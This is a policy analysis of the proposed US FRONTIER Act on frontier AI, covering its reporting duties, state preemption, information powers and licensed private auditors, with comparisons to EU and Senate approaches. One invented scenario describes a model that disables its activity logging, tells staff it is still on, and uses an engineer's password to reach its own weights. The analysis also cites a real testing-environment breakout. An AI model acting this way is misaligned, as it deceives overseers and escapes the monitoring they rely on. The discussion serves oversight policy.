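The bill makes no exception for open-weight models, unlike the White House framework of August 2026, which reportedly covers only closed ones. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", a change in deployment significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If it does, a developer that first offers a model as an online service and publishes the weights two weeks later, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, must submit a second report. This is sensible, since users can remove the safeguards from a model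 they have downloaded.

The bill is less clear about those who modify a published model. If the developer in the example above publishes its model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 5 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^26. The bill's count includes "the original training run", so the second company might become a frontier developer after doing about 5% of the training computation. The bill could also be read to require that a company use more than 10^26 operations itself. The first reading would surprise many small companies that adapt open models, and the second would leave a heavily modified model uncovered. Congress should choose between them in the text, because the bill does not direct the Under Secretary to settle this by rule.

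The bill is more explicit about which models an emergency order covers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the named model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

### The three state laws

Three states have passed frontier AI laws of their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 shortly before the June draft came out. All three use the 10^26 threshold. They require large developers to publish a framework, and frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. The main differences, most of them from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, are these:

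| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Large developers | Large developers, plus licensed assessors for very large ones |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

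(The fines for the FRONTIER Act are for breaches of its reporting and auditing duties. Violating an emergency order costs more.)

The bill would largely replace these laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If those laws are the targets, the word "new" is a strange choice, because a state could argue that obligations it imposed before Congress acted are not new. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and control over what their own agencies buy.

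California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, and those protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. That would be fortunate, since the bill has no whistleblower protections.

### One national rule or stronger state ones

The sponsors want to avoid what Scott Peters, a California Democrat, calls "a fifty-state patchwork". The three current laws are so similar that a developer could meet most of their requirements with one set of documents. The sponsors' case is stronger for the future, when states might demand incompatible tests or audits of the same model.

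Bullock, a lawyer writing about the June draft, makes a better case for federal law by arguing that the states lack the capacity to oversee developers well. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it publish more. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Commerce could set minimum standards for frameworks and auditors. It would also gain experience that the federal government may need quickly if the risks grow.

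Even so, Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. For three years, it would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Courts would probably have applied that to laws well beyond frontier safety, such as a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. More importantly, states would have lost the chance to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, and they have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Bullock would accept a federal law that displaced state rules on catastrophic risk only where it replaced them with strong federal ones.

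The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that trade by listing three areas, but it drops the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that this would restrict the states permanently. The nonprofit, which campaigns for AI regulation, also objects that states would lose their powers on the day the bill became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and the market for licensed assessors could take years to develop. California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement for a year while no federal one applied. Congress could easily avoid this by delaying preemption in each area until the federal duty starts.

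The group also worries that courts could apply the clause to ordinary harms to patients and consumers, and the wording on incident reports supports this worry. That wording covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to catastrophic ones, and it protects developers of any size. A state might be unable to make the developer of a medical model report errors that injured patients, even though the federal bill would not require those reports either. The same wording makes the one-way thresholds riskier. If Commerce raised the computing threshold and a developer dropped out of federal incident reporting, its state could not require the reports instead.

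## Powers to demand information from developers

Commerce has compelled frontier developers to answer its questions before, under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The FRONTIER Act would make reporting compulsory again under a statute written for that purpose, but it would give the department weaker investigative tools than the 1950 law does.

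### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let presidents direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a court can punish someone who ignores it. The section also lets officials inspect premises and records. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. BIS uses this power to conduct its mandatory industrial surveys.

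Under Biden's order, companies training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. BIS ran a pilot survey in early 2024.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made this routine:

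1. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it had carried out a covered activity or planned one within six months.
2. BIS would send it questions about training, security, the ownership of weights and the results of safety tests.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

The rule would have covered training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with its machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second. Running at full speed, a cluster right at the 10^20 threshold would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a covered model. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have learned who could train a frontier model, often before they started.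 BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Commerce never finished the rule.

The revocation did not change the Act, so a president could probably order a new survey without going to Congress. But the power to demand information is temporary. Congress renewed it in 2018 until September 30, 2025, and any survey after that date needs a further extension. The power must also be used for national defence, which includes studying whether American industry can support it. Questions about stolen weights or a model's hacking ability fit that purpose well, but questions about whether a chatbot manipulates its users would be much harder to justify, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an ambiguous statute. No court has ruled on Biden's use of the Act.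 A survey can only gather information, so it can't make a company run a test it has not already run.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would give Commerce several regular sources of information. The duties depend on a developer's tier.

| Duty | Lowest tier it applies to | Timing | What Commerce receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large | Every year, and after a sale or material change | Names, offices, main owners, three contacts |
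| Release report | All frontier developers | By the time of release | The public report, plus an unredacted copy if the developer blacks anything out |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Date, explanation, and whether internal use was involved |
| Internal-use summary | Large | Every three months, unless Commerce agrees to another schedule | Summary of the developer's risk assessment |
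| Compliance audit | Large | Every year | Redacted report |
| Independent assessment | Very large | At least every six months | Full report, with supporting material on request |

As with a licence, a large developer would need a current registration filing to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the bill gives Commerce no grounds for rejecting a complete filing from a developer that has paid its fee. The filing would contain little about AI. A private company would list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, but would not have to list its models, computing clusters or planned training runs. BIS's 2024 rule focused on those technical details instead of ownership. A new laboratory below the spending threshold would not have to register, so Commerce might not learn that the laboratory had a frontier model until it released the model or reported an incident.

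The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI could easily afford. The fine for breaching the other reporting duties can reach $1 million a day. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, would have to sue for either fine, because Commerce could not impose it itself.

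A release report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the catastrophic risk assessments that the developer's own frontier AI framework calls for, the results of those assessments, and the part outsiders played in them. A company in the lowest tier does not have to write a framework, so its report might contain almost nothing about risk. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing the report, provided it sends Commerce a copy by the time of the release.

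The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights (or theft or alteration of them), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm and that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

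These definitions leave much open to dispute. The bill does not define loss of control. Deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and does not count in a test designed to provoke it. After July's breakout from a developer's testing environment, Representative Houchin said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Houchin's bill would still keep most of the details private. Developers would report to Commerce confidentially, and Commerce's yearly report to Congress and the president, starting in 2028, would contain only anonymised and combined information.

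The internal-use summary is the most valuable of the regular reports because it may be the only one that covers a large developer's best model before release. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the bill does not specify what either must contain. A developer could send two cautious paragraphs every quarter and plausibly claim to have complied. The Under Secretary could set formats and procedures by rule, which might help, although *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

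### No subpoena and no inspections

The bill does not give Commerce a general power to subpoena documents, question employees under oath or inspect a developer's premises. A registered developer has to name a person who is "responsible for receiving inquiries", but the bill does not require that person to answer them. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, can order a company to answer its questions in a special report, and has used this power on AI companies.

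Commerce's powers over very large developers would come closest to investigative powers. It could order one to obtain an extra assessment from an independent verification organization at any time, for example after an incident. It could also ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it. Refusing to hand over that material, however, is not on the bill's list of violations that carry a fine. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, but until the court did so, the developer could refuse without risking a fine under the bill.

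Two clauses conflict over whether Commerce can get the full yearly compliance audit. The audit clause entitles Commerce only to a redacted copy, even on request. The clause on redactions requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish in redacted form, which seems to include the audit report. Courts often prefer the more specific of two conflicting rules, so a developer that wanted to withhold the full audit would have a decent argument. The sponsors should fix this, because redacted passages can matter a great deal, as METR's reviewers found with Anthropic's risk report.

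If the Attorney General sued a developer for breaking the reporting rules, the government's lawyers could demand documents through discovery. But they would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for those grounds might be in documents they didn't yet have.

Employees could fill some of the gap. The bill lets anyone, including a developer's own staff, report an incident confidentially. The June draft from which it grew, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the sponsors dropped that section. *Congress moves at tech pace* says employees can tell the Under Secretary what they know but "can't keep their job afterward". That overstates the danger in states with their own protections, but an engineer elsewhere would be taking a serious risk. Restoring the section would be an easy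 improvement, and an especially important one in a bill without subpoenas.

### The Senate's proposed duty of care

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a bill that took a different approach. It would have created a "duty of care", a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

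Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* how Commerce might enforce the requirement. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. These details came from a Senate aide and a lobbyist, and the negotiators were still debating them.

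The Senate proposal would give the Secretary a broader power than any in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, under which developers file set reports at set times. The Secretary could ask about a danger that nobody had foreseen when Congress wrote the law, and the developer would have to produce the evidence. The auditors could then check the answer against the product itself.

Rozen could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable". Courts usually start with what similar companies do, but that standard offers little protection if the whole industry is careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A court could treat AI developers the same way, but only after something had gone badly wrong. Commerce could make the duty more useful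 by publishing examples of what it expects, perhaps based on NIST's guidance. Otherwise, careless developers could describe almost anything as reasonable, and even cautious ones would not know when they had done enough.

Besides requiring information, the proposal would have let the government block the release of certain models, a decision companies could have challenged in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

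The talks fell apart quickly. Cruz had already cancelled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go, after Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns publicly. On September 14, Trump said the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules.

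The talks had stalled by September 29. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the duty of care is best treated as an idea that has been seriously discussed, and its details as provisional.

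### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has the kind of power the FRONTIER Act lacks. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models made available in the EU, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk.

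Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn the developer about fines for wrong or misleading answers. Its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, which in practice probably means negotiating over what the company will hand over. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to request information for the panel's work.

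If the developer's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

A developer that refuses either demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million. A fine of $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act would take 600 days to reach the same amount, ignoring exchange rates.

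The European powers apply mainly to models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff may have little to report to Brussels. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require at least a quarterly summary from such a developer. Congress could combine the two approaches by covering internal models, as the FRONTIER Act does, and letting Commerce ask follow-up questions, as the European Commission can.

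### An invented incident

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and a fictional company, Wexcombe, is a large developer but not a very large one. Its engineers use an unreleased model to write code.

On Monday morning an engineer at Wexcombe notices that six hours of activity records are missing from a research cluster. By 4 p.m. on Tuesday the security team has established that the model turned off the recording and then told staff it was still on. The model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring. If the incident also shows materially increased catastrophic risk, Wexcombe must report it by 4 p.m. on Friday. The company's lawyers doubt that it does, since nothing else seems to be missing, and advise waiting.

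At 9 a.m. on Wednesday the team discovers that the model used an engineer's password to open the file containing its own weights. Unauthorised access to weights is reportable without any further finding about risk, and Wexcombe has until 9 a.m. on Saturday to report it. It files at 8:30 that morning. If a court later decided that Tuesday's discovery was already reportable, the report would have been 16 and a half hours late, and the company could owe about $1 million.

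The report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a statement that it involved internal use. Wexcombe doesn't have to attach the surviving records or the model's written reasoning unless a Commerce rule requires it. The Under Secretary must review the report, and any state attorney general who has opted in also receives it. Nobody's life is in immediate danger, so Wexcombe doesn't have to call the police.

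An official at Commerce now wants to see the records to find out whether the model copied its weights elsewhere. She asks the contact listed in Wexcombe's registration, who declines. Because Wexcombe is not a very large developer, she cannot order an independent assessment. She could wait for the next internal-use summary, which might cover the incident in a paragraph, or for the next annual audit. The Secretary could issue an emergency order, but only after determining that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and Commerce would need the records to determine that. BIS could perhaps demand the records under the Defense Production Act, if that power were in force and the Secretary were willing to use it.

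Most companies would probably cooperate at this point, since refusing would look very bad and might prompt the emergency order. But the official would be relying on Wexcombe choosing to cooperate, much as CAISI relies on developers today.

If Wexcombe had already been selling the model in Europe, the Commission could have demanded the records under Article 91 and fined the company for refusing. Under the Senate proposal, the Commerce Secretary could have asked Wexcombe to prove that its precautions were reasonable, which would have been hard without the records.

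### Secrets, leaks and constitutional limits

Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over more information. A description of how a company trained its best model could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and a description of how its safeguards fail would help attackers. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may have to pay compensation when it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. Neither protection stops a foreign intelligence service from stealing the information, and in 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary.

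The FRONTIER Act exempts independent assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries. Commerce could often withhold those under the existing exemption for confidential business information, but it might have to defend each refusal in court. Sharing the reports and summaries with state attorneys general would also create more places from which they could leak. Extending the FRONTIER Act's exemption to cover them would be simple, and the public would lose little, provided Commerce published more about incidents than yearly totals.

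These are mainly reasons to be careful about copying and storing information, and weaker reasons to keep officials from seeing it at all. The bill lets developers require their auditors to read sensitive material on company premises and take nothing away. Congress could give Commerce's inspectors access on the same terms, so Wexcombe's records would never have to be put on a government computer.

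The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination is a limited obstacle because it does not protect companies, and an employee who keeps a company's records generally cannot use it to withhold them. An engineer could still refuse to testify about their own possible crimes. The practical problem is that the bill does not stop an honest incident report from being used as evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. A developer's lawyers would therefore have a reason to decide, as Wexcombe's did, that they did not yet have a reasonable belief.

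A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, once the government's rules take effect. It keeps the reports themselves out of evidence in court, exempts them from public records requests, and lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency subpoena a company that fails to report and then ignores a request for information. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline but includes neither the protections nor the subpoena power. Adding the protections would be fairer to companies that report promptly, and the subpoena power would put more pressure on those that don't.

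A First Amendment challenge is a bigger risk to the public reports than to the confidential ones. Courts readily accept laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that make companies publish opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly argue that "catastrophic risk" is a contested idea and that the government may not force it to publish its views. The government could reply that test results and security measures are facts about a product, which seems right for most of what a release report contains. The developer's argument is much weaker against private reports to a regulator, which companies in banking, medicine and aviation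 file routinely. If developers won such a case, Commerce would probably still get its incident reports and quarterly summaries, but the public could lose access to much of the information the bill would make available.

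## Private auditors licensed by Commerce

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would do most of the close inspection that Commerce officials would lack the power to do. Developers would hire the auditors and give them access to records, staff and systems. The bill does not require the government to test any model and relies mainly on private audits instead.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

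Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own frontier AI framework. Very large developers would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by Commerce, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

A company's framework might require it to give each new model a 20-question quiz on biological weapons and hold back any model that scores over half. A compliance auditor would check that the company gave the quiz and respected the result, so a company with a weak framework could pass its audit every year. An IVO would assess whether 20 questions can reveal anything useful about the danger.

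| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers, probably about five companies |
| Question | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Who can do it | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | Only a licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

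The bill has some sensible rules for compliance audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has to explain any important departure from the framework and assess whether the managers responsible for the framework have real authority.

But Commerce would not license these auditors. They would have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The Illinois law uses nearly identical wording, and Bullock worries that auditors there will compete by being undemanding. That worry applies equally to this bill, because the bill gives the new Under Secretary for AI Security no express power to set standards for auditors.

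### Getting and losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and benchmarks, how it would prescribe and check corrections, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was "adequate to ensure" an acceptable level of risk in the models it assessed.

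An Under Secretary who read this requirement for plans strictly might be unable to license anyone, because nobody has methods that can ensure safety. METR's reviewers, for example, were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk from misalignment.

The bill leaves the definition of independence to the rules, which must at least require IVOs to report their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Many people who can assess frontier models have worked for a company that makes them, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude much of the available talent. The rules would also have to set out how an IVO can be independent of the industry that pays its fees.

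Once hired, an IVO could demand unredacted records, access to systems and time with employees. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to disclose in its report any serious limit on its access. The IVO could hire specialists, for example in biology, but would remain responsible for their work.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it submitted a misleading plan, failed to follow its plan in an important way, lost its independence, neglected its duties or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make.

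This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems even when its client would prefer that it didn't. It may also lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

Developers that are already very large would not have to retain an IVO until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the rules took six months and the first licence another six, the requirement would take effect two years after the bill became law. Licensing a single small firm could start the one-year period for all these developers, even if the firm could serve only one of them.

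### The thirty days after a report

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring often misses AI agents copying files out of the company's network. It recommends a fix and delivers its report on March 1. The bill sets this timetable:

1. **March 1 (day 0).** The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. **By March 15 (day 14).** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation.
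3. **By March 22 (day 21).** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough. It has seven days from receiving the reply, so an early reply brings this deadline forward.
4. **By March 31 (day 30).** The developer files a report with Commerce that includes the IVO's main findings and its opinion. It also publishes a summary of the original assessment and a redacted copy.

The next full assessment would be due by September 1, unless the IVO decided the risks called for an earlier one. If the IVO learned in the meantime that its findings no longer held, perhaps because the model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer would then have 21 days to write a response, get the IVO's opinion on it, and file both with Commerce.

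Sending the report to Commerce on day 0 is a good rule because the developer cannot withhold a finding it dislikes. The developer could still try to get the IVO to soften a finding beforehand, since the bill does not stop an IVO from showing its client a draft.

The public would learn less, because the developer has to publish the original assessment but not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. Someone reading the published assessment in April could learn that the monitoring was weak without learning that the developer had declined to fix it.

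### No clear duty to make corrections

Suppose the developer replies that it will reconsider its monitoring next year, the IVO calls this inadequate, and the developer files that opinion with Commerce on time. The developer has then done everything that the bill's section on IVOs expressly requires. It could also have released a new model on March 10, because releases don't require an IVO's approval. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access, missing a deadline or describing its plans inaccurately, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation.

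The developer might still have to fix the monitoring, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If its framework already promised effective monitoring, the Attorney General could sue it for breaking that promise. Ignoring a written warning would also look very bad in a lawsuit after an accident, and the bill does not protect developers from such lawsuits.

Later regulations might directly require developers to make certain corrections, because the Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But only IVOs hold licences, and the phrase is in a list of rules about them, so it may refer only to an IVO correcting its own failings.

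Bullock found a similar gap in the June draft that the bill is based on. He doubted that courts would let an agency fill it using a general power to write rules, and he wanted Congress to state the duty in the law. Representative Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix the problem. The sponsors added emergency orders in July, and an IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. But the bill would still provide no clear remedy for a serious weakness that is not yet an imminent danger. Congress could require a developer either to make a recommended correction or to persuade the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

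### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

IVOs need a standard for what counts as adequate. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe.

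Federal agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so an attack that kills 1,000 people would cost about $13 billion. If a model that might cause such an attack will almost certainly produce $10 billion of benefits, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the attack is below 10/13, or about 77%. A model with a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people would therefore pass a cost-benefit test, though hardly anyone would call it acceptable.

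The same arithmetic gives a very strict limit for human extinction. Eight billion deaths at $13 million each come to about $10^17, so a model with $10 billion of benefits would fail if its chance of causing extinction were above one in ten million (10^10 / 10^17). By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 million independent trials without a failure to support a claim of a chance that low. An IVO would have to guess the probability, and the result would depend almost entirely on that guess.

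The bill does not require IVOs to use dollar values, and they could give extra weight to deaths or irreversible harm, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would also have to estimate the model's benefits to medicine, business and science, a skill security experts usually lack, and they would get much of their information from the developer.

The standard also compares total benefits with total risk, so a very useful model can pass even if its developer skips cheap precautions. In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge who had written the 1932 tugboat decision, proposed a better test for negligence, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would lower the chance of the 1,000-death attack from 3% to 2%. It would prevent an expected $130 million of harm, so Hand's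 test would require it. The bill's standard would not require the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk at 3%.

It is reasonable to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, because no useful model has zero risk. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, so a standard based only on risk would block some models that make people safer. But most victims of an AI catastrophe, unlike patients who accept a drug's risks to get its benefits, would have had no say. The Under Secretary could improve the standard by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments, for example by requiring IVOs to recommend any precaution whose burden is small relative to the harm it prevents.

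### The case for private auditors

Private firms can hire faster and pay more than the government. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than a good AI researcher can earn at a developer. IVOs could also change their methods without waiting for a new regulation, and several IVOs might try different approaches and catch different problems.

A private auditor is less directly exposed to political pressure than Commerce, which answers to a president who may want a particular company to succeed or fail. METR's work at Anthropic also shows that a private organisation can get deep access to a developer and still publish unwelcome conclusions. But METR is a nonprofit with a reputation to protect, and a commercial firm that depends on a few clients might behave differently.

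### What happens when clients pay

The record of financial auditing is a good reason to worry about private auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work, but companies still pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the result is still poor after two decades of supervision.

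Product certification has similar problems. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that PIP paid, certified its quality controls. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO request access at any time but does not mention unannounced visits, so the Under Secretary should add them to the rules.

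The most useful evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same change in incentives seems likely to have a similar effect on AI auditing, although AI is harder to measure than pollution.

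The bill includes only part of this remedy. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could probably ask a different IVO to do it. But the developer would still choose its regular IVO and could apparently replace it after a harsh report. The bill bans compliance auditors' fees from depending on the result, but an equivalent rule for IVOs would have to come from regulations. Having Commerce collect the fees and assign the IVOs would be better. At a minimum, a developer that changes its IVO should have to explain why to Commerce, just as public companies must tell investors when they change auditors.

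### Few firms and little liability

With only about five very large developers to serve, each IVO might have one or two clients, and losing one could ruin it. Commerce might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if nobody could take over its work. Andersen's collapse had left four big accounting firms when, in 2005, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, probably in part because they feared leaving only three. The bill directs the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

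Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a 2005 law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model, even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids IVOs to lie but sets no fine for it, so the main penalty would be losing the licence.

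Some immunity makes sense because few insurers would cover a 50-person firm against a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms would enter the market without protection. But the bill grants more immunity than it needs to. Germany limits financial auditors' liability for negligence without eliminating it, and Congress could similarly make a careless IVO liable for a few times its annual fees.

### Anthropic's draft bill

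A weaker version of private auditing became public in October 2026. In June, Anthropic had published its Advanced AI Framework, which called for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). It would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the proposal with the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the framework that it was more confident about some parts than others.

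The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would require evaluators to register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. It would let developers pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

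Under the draft, evaluators would be registered but not licensed. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), they could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete with each other in the same way as in Illinois. The draft therefore had the main weakness of client-paid auditing but lacked the FRONTIER Act's main protection against it.

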